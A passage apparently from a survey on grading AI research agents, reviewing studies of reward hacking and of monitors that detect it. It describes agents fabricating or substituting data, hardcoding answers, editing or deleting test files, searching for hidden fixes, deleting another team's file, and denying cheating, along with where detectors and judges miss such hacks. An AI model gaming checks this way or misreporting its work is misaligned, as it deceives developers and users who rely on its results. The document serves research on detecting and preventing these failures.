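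The majority of a three-model jury agreed with the majority of experts on 69.2% of goals. Chance alone would have given about 56%, so κ was 0.297, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. κ varied widely between individual judges, from 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking to 0.27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.08 for Claude-4-Sonnet. With only 100 goals, each κ has a margin of error of about 0.2.

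Claude-4-Sonnet's scores determined where training stopped, but on single pairs of plans it agreed with the experts hardly more often than chance. Its average score over hundreds of goals may still have followed real quality, since errors in different directions cancel out. However, the experts never compared the step-100 plans with later ones. The case for over-optimisation after step 120 therefore rests on a disagreement between two models and on the invented results in the later plans. Those results are hard to explain without over-optimisation, though they come from a few published examples.

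There was no expert study in medicine or the other sciences. Scoring by rubric, the jury rated the trained models' plans about 14% higher than the untrained model's in medicine and 12% higher on the preprints, in relative terms. When the judges compared whole plans without the goal-specific criteria, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro still preferred the trained models' plans in 56% to 69% of cases. Claude-4-Sonnet preferred them in only 29%, even though it had given them higher rubric scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal in medical answers, but here only one of the three judges showed it, and that judge agreed least with the experts.

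## Grading experiment logs, data pipelines and finished studies

The obvious way to grade an agent's finished experiment is by the number it produced, but a mistake or a trick at any step between the raw data and the results file can raise that number. Agents already work towards such numbers on real problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that improve models' scores on public safety benchmarks.

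### From raw data to the reported number

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent trains a classifier to tell photographs of faulty machine parts from photographs of sound ones. It holds out 1,000 photographs, half of each kind, as a test set. The classifier gets 800 right, so the agent should report 80% accuracy. The table lists one possible problem at each stage, the result the agent would then report, and the trace the problem would leave.

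| Stage | What goes wrong | Reported result | Trace in the code or logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the data | A script drops 100 blurred test photographs, of which the classifier would have got 40 right | 760 of 900, or 84.4% | A filter in the script; the test set shrinks from 1,000 rows to 900 |
| Splitting the data | 200 test photographs have copies in the training set, and the classifier has memorised them all | 840 of 1,000, or 84% | Identical files on both sides of the split; no step that removes duplicates first |
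| Choosing settings | The agent tries 20 equally good versions on the test set and keeps the best | About 82.4% | 20 test evaluations in the log, one in the paper |
| Repeating the run | Five random seeds give 77%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 83%, and the agent reports only the best | 83% | Five finished runs in the log, one in the paper |
| Measuring | The classifier catches 460 faulty parts and clears 340 sound ones, and the agent reports only the share of faulty parts caught | 92% | An evaluation script that computes something other than what the task asked for |
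| Saving the result | The agent types a number into the results file | Anything | A number written directly into the code; no evaluation command before the file appears |

Reporting only the best of 20 versions of a model inflates the result, because the highest score is partly luck. Reporting only the best random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run such as the starting weights, inflates it for the same reason. Suppose 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 1,000 photographs. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the measurements were independent, the highest would be on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or 82.4%. Versions tested on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual inflation would be smaller. Picking the version with the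 highest test score is best-of-n selection with the test score as the grader. To avoid the problem, researchers choose between versions on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end.

Several of these faults can be honest mistakes, and dropping blurred photographs is correct if the classifier will never have to deal with one. But if a careless split raises the score, training reinforces it as much as it would a deliberate trick. A grader of experiments therefore has to catch errors as well as cheating. It can rarely do so from the write-up, because a sentence such as "the classifier reached 84% on held-out photographs" reads the same whether or not the training set contained copies of those photographs.

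### What two automated research systems did

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four such pitfalls. Each system plans a study, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. The task was to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as whether a string contains exactly three triangles. The researchers invented this task so that the systems' language models couldn't have memorised the answers.

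To test for cherry-picked benchmarks, researchers had two AI research systems each choose four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to hard and had meaningless names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose about evenly across five levels of difficulty. When it was also shown the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

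To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that a properly trained and tested classifier could score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would be a sign that something had gone wrong. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test data. But in two of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs and five of The AI Scientist v2's, the system replaced the data it was given with a subset or with made-up data. Three of those runs reported 100% accuracy and another reported 97.48%. Agent Laboratory's papers didn't mention the substitution, and some of The AI Scientist v2's didn't either.

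To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues set a task with two equally valid measures of accuracy and made one of them come out lower. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on the order in which the measures were listed. When the shape-based measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system.

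The clearest failure was selection after the fact. Both systems run several versions of an experiment, and a language model then picks one to develop or report, so it acts as a learned grader. The researchers gave the model five candidates whose training, validation and test scores all agreed on which was best. They then reversed the test scores, so the best candidate by training and validation had the worst test score.

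| Candidate the grader picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both graders used the test scores, and the one in The AI Scientist v2 followed them about half the time even when all the other evidence contradicted them. The design is as much at fault as the models, since a developer can withhold the test scores until the system has made its choice.

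These systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about today's agents. More recent audits of agents still find the same kinds of error.

### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the pitfalls afterwards. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code, and answered yes or no on whether the project had the pitfall.

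| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Clean projects accused, paper alone | Clean projects accused, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

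With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than a coin toss. Its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75 when it also had the logs and code. F1 combines precision (the share of accusations that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a balanced set like this one, an auditor that flagged every project would score 0.67, so 0.48 is very poor and 0.75 is only fair.

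The comparison is a little unfair to the auditor that saw only the paper. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and edited the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained nothing for that auditor to find. But this is also the point of the experiment, because real leakage usually leaves the paper looking normal too. The table also doesn't separate the value of the logs from that of the code.

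The auditor with full access would still perform poorly on ordinary work. If 20 of every 1,000 projects had a pitfall, it would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag about 294 clean ones, so only about one flag in 20 would be correct. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but it could do little to detect pitfalls from a paper that doesn't contain the evidence.

### What evidence a grader needs

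*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) explains why a better model doesn't solve this. The machine-parts paper would contain the same text whether the classifier really was 84% accurate or copied photographs had raised its measured accuracy from 80% to 84%. A grader that reads only the paper therefore has no basis for giving different verdicts in the two cases, and must be wrong in one of them. Background knowledge helps a little, for example when a result is too good to be plausible, but it is unreliable.

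Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured the effect on seven public datasets of answers, summaries and translations. They compared "blind" judges, which were given an output without the material it was supposed to follow, with "informed" judges, which were given both. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when blind and between 0.775 and 0.795 when informed; guessing would score 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the lowest-scoring informed judge still scored well above the highest-scoring blind one.

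None of the datasets contained experiment logs, so applying the results to research takes care. A judge that saw only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. Similar trimming would be useful for logs, which can run to millions of characters. But while the sentence that supports or contradicts a claim in an answer usually resembles the claim, the evidence in a log may not. In the machine-parts experiment, the passage nearest to "84% accuracy" would be the evaluation command, and the fault would be in a splitting script that the agent ran hours earlier. A developer who trims the log to what looks relevant could easily cut out the evidence.

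Requiring citations is easier to carry over to logs, where the judge can cite numbered commands. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, and the judge found almost as many errors as before.

Giving a judge a reference answer can make it less accurate. When a judge of news summaries was given a correct, human-written summary along with the article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge began to reject true sentences because they weren't in the reference summary. A reference did improve the judge's accuracy on questions with a single right answer. But there are usually several sound ways to run an experiment, so a grader that compares an agent's experiment with a published one may penalise a good alternative.

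The result most relevant to training comes from a test in which a model revised its answers in response to a judge's complaints. The answers had to meet requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. They met 84% of these requirements before revision and 70% after one round of feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. A plain request to revise, without feedback, raised the share to 87%, and feedback from a judge that could see the instructions raised it to 88%. The blind judge's feedback led the model to meet 90 requirements it had missed and break 331 it had met. In a smaller test over three rounds, the share fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

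That is over-optimisation without any change to the model's weights. Few developers would hide the whole task from a grader, as was done with the blind judge, but hiding only the specific requirements and leaving the rest of the user's request visible did nearly as much damage. Blind feedback did harm more reliably than informed feedback helped. On arithmetic problems, answers got slightly worse with one informed judge and better with another. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed, so the measurements are a better guide than the theory.

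### Checking the log before marking the work

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a grader for experiments that starts with the log. Its 461 tasks come from 51 published machine learning papers. An agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and a code repository with the key scripts removed, and must design and run the experiment and draw a conclusion.

A language model first checks the agent's log for three violations: opening the original paper, switching to another version of the code with the version-control tool Git, and substituting fake, hard-coded or placeholder data for real results. If it finds one, it looks for a likely cause, such as a program crash. Next, it compares the agent's design, code and conclusion with those of the published study. Finally, a program runs the agent's code in a clean environment to check whether it works and produces the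 expected outputs.

The order matters because an experiment that never happened can still get a high mark on any of the later checks. Some of the agents Kon and colleagues tested often wrote plausible designs and code without running anything, and still got partial credit. An agent could also write a believable conclusion without a valid experiment, and mock code sometimes ran without errors. The average score was 20.6% when only the log check counted. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be right, to 0.4% when the code did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run. The agents were early 2025 models, so these low scores are out of date, but the gap between the partial and combined scores shows how much credit a grader can give an experiment that fails as a whole.

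Requiring experiments to pass every check also means that more good ones are rejected. If each of four independent checks wrongly rejects 10% of good experiments, only 66% of them pass all four. The comparison with the published study is the check most likely to reject good work, for the reason Kumar and colleagues' summaries illustrate.

### One bad command among hundreds

EXP-Bench's monitor looks for a short list of known violations. An agent under pressure to raise a number may find others. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, built a test called HackBench to see how well language models can find them in the full record of an experiment. It covers 13 long machine learning tasks, in which an agent works through a terminal and a program scores the result. The researchers sorted the hacks into eight types:

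| Type of hack | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Writing a fake results file with a perfect score |
| Grader hijack | Editing the scoring code to keep the best seed, not the average |
| Label leakage | Adding the test set to the training data |
| Omission | Reporting the best checkpoint when the task asks for the final one |
| Synthetic substitution | Swapping the required evaluation model for a smaller one |
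| Skipping the work | Presenting saved predictions from older methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Forcing predictions to match the known balance of classes in the test set |
| Measurement exploit | Returning dummy text during a speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second |

Most of these correspond to a stage of the machine-parts experiment. The last two depend on task details, and a grader that doesn't understand the task may mistake them for legitimate tuning. Li and colleagues mention a contest to train a small language model quickly, where agents froze weights or stopped training as soon as they reached the target. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, needed the contest's human maintainer to distinguish such tricks from real improvements.

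The researchers wanted to collect natural hacks, but their agents, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it, and then only in a few ways. They found 41 natural cases by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen the records in pieces and then checking its findings by hand. To get more variety, they made 128 synthetic cases. GLM-5.2 inserted the commands for a chosen type of hack into the record of an honest run and changed the later outputs to fit. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then checked that each insertion was a hack and that the record was still consistent, and people settled their disagreements.

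A typical record has over a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is part of a hack. The model under test reads the whole record, with every command numbered, and lists the numbers of the hacking commands.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
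| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Li and colleagues calculate F1 for each record and then average the scores, so the reported F1 is lower than one calculated from the average precision and recall. Even the best model missed over a quarter of the hacking commands in an average record. GLM-5.2 came last although it had written the synthetic hacks, so inserting a hack seems much easier than finding one.

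HackBench scores models on identifying the exact command, but for training it would be enough to know that the record contains a hack. A model that lists the right command and one innocent one gets an F1 of 67% for that record. Models would probably do better at detecting whether a record contains a hack than the table suggests, but HackBench can't test this because all 169 of its records contain one. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how often a model would falsely accuse an honest agent, and false accusations were the main weakness of Luo and colleagues' auditor. The labels may also favour some models. A natural hack could enter the benchmark only if GPT-5.6 Sol had noticed something suspicious, so hacks that this model tends to miss are probably under-represented.

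### Audits during training

A developer can use such a monitor to correct rewards during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes a grader that examines a group of trajectories and sets the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before the software calculates advantages. A hack that scores 1 in a group with seven honest failures would otherwise get an advantage of +2.65. After the correction, every reward in the group is zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. If the monitor misses the hack, the hack keeps its advantage of +2.65. If the monitor wrongly flags the only honest success in a group, the policy loses a useful training signal.

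Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout Xiaomi's training runs. This low rate is reassuring only to the extent that the grader is accurate, because a policy that learned to hide its hacks would also keep it low. Xiaomi also audits trajectories separately from the reward and uses the findings to repair the tasks.

Other audits have reported very different rates. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, found four confirmed hacks in 4,352 trajectories, all in repeated runs of one task. *BenchShield* (2026) found hacking in 314 of 456, or 69%. The rates come from different tasks and safeguards, so they don't show that one set of agents is more honest than another. A single flawed task can also produce many hacks if agents attempt it often enough.

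*BenchShield* reports that agents usually did legitimate work first and turned to an exploit midway, so inspecting the files before the run or the answer after it would miss the exploit. Some attempted hacks failed because they relied on a feature of the workspace that the scoring program ignored. Annotators could tell these from successful hacks only where records of the reward and the scoring program's output had survived. A good audit log therefore needs to record what happened to the score as well as what the agent did.

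Developers also need to audit trajectories they reuse as training examples. They often keep only the highest-scoring runs, and as *Occamy-1.0* points out, this can turn an accidental hack into an example for the next model to copy. Automated screening can also fail. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that harmful training data had passed an automated screen after repeated attempts.

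### Model reviewers of finished papers

Most model reviewers of scientific papers see only the paper, like Luo and colleagues' auditor without the logs. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that model reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%, often while raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

An honest study can also score higher if it is written to suit the reviewer. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested this on 984 papers from the shared review system of the main computational linguistics conferences, about a third of which had been rejected. The model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. The same model then edited the paper in response to the review, and the cycle repeated ten times. In one version of the experiment, the model could make only cosmetic changes, such as clarifying or reorganising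 the text. In another, it could do anything that might get the paper accepted, including inventing results. A third version neither encouraged nor ruled out deeper changes. For comparison, the model also reviewed the unedited papers repeatedly.

| Editing allowed | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated reviews only) | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% |
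| No explicit limit | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% |
| Anything, including invented results | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% |

Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of the papers, but the scores of 27% rose with no editing because the reviewer's scores vary. The real effect is fairly small, though unlikely to be chance. It was larger for papers that the human reviewers had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell. Allowing the model to invent results raised scores no more than cosmetic editing did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model seldom fabricated evidence outright, and that the methods it added may have made the papers inconsistent.

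No human reviewers read the edited papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the papers had improved. Cosmetic editing can make the writing clearer, which is a real improvement, but it can't make a study's findings truer or its experiments sounder. A developer who used the review score as a reward for good research would be rewarding presentation. Ten rounds of editing is also very weak optimisation compared with a training run. On the other hand, the editor and the reviewer were the same model, and the researchers didn't test whether the edits would also raise the score from a different one.

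It is hard to find a reference grader that would reveal over-optimisation. When the same model reviewed each paper three times with the same prompt, its scores differed for 40.5% of papers. The most accurate combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, barely better than the 0.68-point error from giving every paper a score of 2.5. Human reviewers are not a reliable standard either, since their scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.264.

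## How tests, scoring scripts and proof checkers are gamed

When human and model reviewers disagree this much, a developer may prefer to score work with a program. A programmatic verifier gives the same verdict every time, but its score is still a proxy reward. A test suite measures whether code passes certain tests, while the developer wants code that works on every valid input, and a policy can exploit any gap between them.

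A wrong program can pass correct tests if none of them covers the inputs it gets wrong. Sometimes the fault is in the harness, the software that runs the tests and turns the results into a score. Sometimes the policy can alter the tests or the harness, usually because it works in the same folder. Adding tests fixes incomplete coverage, but it doesn't fix a harness that ignores the results or stop the policy from rewriting a test file.

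METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in scoring code or interfering with the task's setup. When asked, the same models disavowed cheating, so they seemed to know that users wouldn't want it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues grouped past incidents under eight recurring flaws and turned these into a checklist for benchmark designers.

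### Wrong programs that pass

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the number of days in February for any year. The visible tests expect 28 for 2023, 29 for 2024 and 28 for 1900. A policy could submit this:

`return 29 if year == 2024 else 28`

The function passes all three tests and gets the same reward as a correct one, although it is wrong for 2028. A hidden test on any other leap year would expose it. A subtler version is harder to catch:

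`return 29 if year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900 else 28`

The choice of test inputs matters more than the number of tests. For example, a leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 is right for every year from 1901 to 2099. A hundred more tests within that range would not reveal its error, but a single test on 2100 would, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

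*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) measured the effect of adding one well-chosen edge case to the tests for programs that models had repaired after a software library changed its interface. The ordinary tests accepted 51.7% of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs, and adding the edge case cut this to 11.4%. For another model, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. The edge case didn't reject any correct programs. The samples were small (43 and 23 wrong programs), but the results suggest that an edge case that catches one model's mistakes may miss most of another's.

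The same weakness affects verifiers for other kinds of task. Fetanat cites work by Helff and colleagues that compared ways of checking answers to inductive reasoning tasks, in which the solver has to work out a general rule from examples. They found that one method rewarded shortcuts that a stricter one rejected. In an invented example, a puzzle labels 2, 8 and 14 "yes" and 3 and 9 "no", and the intended rule is "even numbers". A weak verifier only checks that the submitted rule labels these five numbers correctly, so it accepts "yes for 2, 8 and 14, otherwise no". A strict verifier also tests the rule on numbers that weren't in the puzzle. Under the weak verifier, a policy gets full reward for memorising the examples, which is usually easier than finding the rule.

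### Four faults in one harness

Fetanat's cross-scorer study gives an unusually frank account of a faulty harness. After writing the first analysis, Fetanat audited the software that ran the code tests and found four defects:

| Defect | What could pass as a result |
|---|---|
| The harness defined the function containing HumanEval's tests but never called it | Any HumanEval answer that loaded without an error |
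| It stored the tests for APPS, another set of programming problems, as text and never ran them | Any APPS answer that ran without an error |
| Six analysis scripts counted partial credit above 0.5 as a full pass | A program that failed nearly half its tests |
| The harness let the submitted code influence how it compared answers | A program that returned an object claiming to equal anything |

Each defect could only turn failures into passes, so every affected score was too high. Such errors are easy to overlook because researchers have less reason to investigate a good result. By contrast, when function names missing from the MBPP prompts made working code fail, the scores looked suspiciously low.

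The faults also ruined some of the training. Fetanat had trained three models on code with rewards labelled exact match, numerical tolerance and code execution. On code, all three rewards used the same faulty harness, so Fetanat dropped those models from the study. One of them was the test-trained copy that later produced many stray brackets. Fetanat kept the models trained on the judges' verdicts because the judges had never used the harness.

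HumanEval was used only for evaluation, but some of the training problems came from APPS, so the unused APPS tests probably harmed training the most. If all eight answers to an APPS problem ran without errors, all eight would pass, and GRPO would get no training signal from them. If some crashed, the policy would learn to write programs that don't crash, whether or not their output is correct.

Repairing a harness can introduce the opposite error. A later version gave 0 to any problem whose tests it couldn't safely extract, without running the submitted code. According to Fetanat's audit notes, those problems should be excluded, since counting them as failures would make the scores too low. The corrected scores predated this change, so Fetanat considered them doubtful and withheld them too.

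Fetanat recommends checking a scorer with negative controls, which here are programs known to be wrong. One empty function per problem would have exposed the unused tests in minutes. Empty functions wouldn't have exposed the faulty comparison, because only a program written to exploit that fault would trigger it. A developer therefore also needs some controls written deliberately to exploit the scorer.

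The faulty comparison also gave the policy a mild way to alter the checker, since the submitted code could change what "equal" meant. An agent that works through a terminal can often alter the checker more directly, by editing the expected answers or the script that reads them. The standard protection is to run the final tests from a fresh copy that the agent has never been able to access. This protects the files, but the tests may still be incomplete.

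### Hidden tests, file checks and a model judge

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) made cheating easy and compared three ways to detect it. The study used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. An agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a solution file, a file of test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit any of these. The researchers withheld a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

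Gabor and colleagues used three detectors. The first flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one. The second flagged any change to the test files. The third was a language model that was given the problem and the final code, but not the tests, and classified the solution as legitimate or not. They then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

They classed hardcoded answers and most changes to the test files as reward hacking, and counted "heuristic" solutions separately. One heuristic solution solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for all larger ones, because 0 was usually the right answer. The table covers the 145 problems with sound tests.

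| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Changed the test files before the final test run | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

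The withheld tests caught only four of Claude Code's 33 hardcoded or heuristic solutions. They were meant to catch solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the withheld ones, and 26 of the 33 failed even the visible tests. Of the remaining seven, three passed everything because the withheld cases came from the same unrepresentative set as the visible ones. Similarly, testing the February function on more years between 1901 and 2099 would not have revealed its error.

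The withheld tests also flagged honest work. Across the three agents and 154 problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one. Four of these were honest attempts; three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

The model judge did much better. On the 145 problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known case. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors at all. The withheld tests added very little to such a judge. But the 308 solutions used to compare judges included only 12 confirmed hacks, far too few to rank the better judges. The researchers also didn't review every unflagged solution, so a hack that fooled every detector would probably have counted as legitimate.

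Withheld tests are still useful in a training reward. Gabor and colleagues were trying to detect cheating, and for that purpose flagging an honest program that runs too slowly is a false alarm. A training reward should reject that program anyway, because it doesn't do the task. Withheld tests are also inexpensive to run, and a policy can't change their results by adding a misleading comment.

Short contest programs are probably an easy case for a judge, too. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger software projects, which fits the HackBench results.

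The remaining nine problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers. One problem calls for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. A huge number of pairs do for the input 1, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Hardcoding was close to the only way to pass some of these tests, so training on such problems teaches the policy to hardcode, even though the verifier's error is that it's too strict. The GPT-5 judge also did worse on these problems, with two false alarms and two misses, although it's debatable whether some of these cases were hacks.

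### How often current models cheat

Two reports from late 2026 cover newer agents than that experiment did, and their findings seem at first to conflict. In one, nearly every model tried to find a hidden answer, while in the other, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models hardly ever cheated.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine models on 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. Developers usually build such tasks by restoring a copy of a project to the day before a fix and using the tests for that fix as the hidden tests. If the copy still contains later history, the agent can look up the answer. Gui removed that history, blocked the network and made the files read-only, so any search for the answer would fail but still show up in the log.

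Eight of the models came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax. They typically began with honest work and searched for the fix once they got stuck. Some looked through the project's history, then the version-control system's internal storage, then the rest of the disk. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model tried to find the fix. The other two tasks, a malformed email address and a missing file-type label, were trivial.

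MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on eight of nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code made none. The nine exclude a build-system task where, as Gui accepts, looking through installed packages is ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui included for comparison, searched only on that task.

Gui's tables record whether a type of attempt appeared in any of a model's three runs on a task, which makes attempts look more frequent than a rate per run would. A model that tried in 30% of its runs would have a 66% chance of trying at least once in three. Some of the listed commands, such as looking for installed source code, could be innocent on tasks other than the build-system one. Gui thinks the models learned to search because their training environments leaked answers. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it tested only finished models.

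The other report is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

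Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the definition includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, which involved no test suite, an agent assigned to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| | Gui | Gray Swan |
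|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 software tasks, chosen because they are challenging | 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks |
| What counts | Looking for the hidden fix, even though it isn't there | Any of several kinds of cheating or overstepping |
| How it counts | Types of attempt in three runs of each task | Share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios |
| OpenAI models | Not tested | Lowest rate of all, 0.8% |
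| Anthropic models | Almost no attempts (Opus 4.8) | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| Z.ai and Moonshot models | Attempts on many tasks, except by Kimi K2.7 Code | Among the highest rates |

The two sets of results are compatible, because Gui's "nearly every model" describes a group with no OpenAI models and only one from Anthropic, which behaved well on hard tasks too. Developers do seem to differ, since two quite different tests found a difference. Gray Swan's low figures for OpenAI are weaker evidence about hard software tasks, because Gui found that attempts to game the tests were rare on easy problems and didn't test any OpenAI model on the hard ones.

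Other tests have found higher rates of cheating for slightly older OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five of them had all cheated in cybersecurity exercises, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which offers shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. The tasks and definitions in these tests differ too much to treat the fall from 14.1% for GPT-5.4 to 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra as a steady improvement.

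How often a model cheats can depend as much on the situation as on the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) covers 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the basic prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and removing those passes lowered the pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under it, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test environment. Instructions can also fail completely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives figures from another test, in which a model hacked 80% of the time under the original prompt and 95% of the time when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

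*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents affect one another, using 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it also cheated. The agents shared a record of their work, and no training was involved. The results suggest that a cheating rate measured on a lone agent may be far too low for a team.

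Even a very low rate of cheating can grow during reinforcement learning. If a policy cheats in 0.8% of attempts, about 6% of its groups of eight attempts will contain at least one cheat. On a task the policy can't solve honestly, a lone successful cheat gets the largest possible advantage. Training then makes the cheat more common, so the rate before training is a poor predictor of the rate at the end.

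### What a proof checker guarantees

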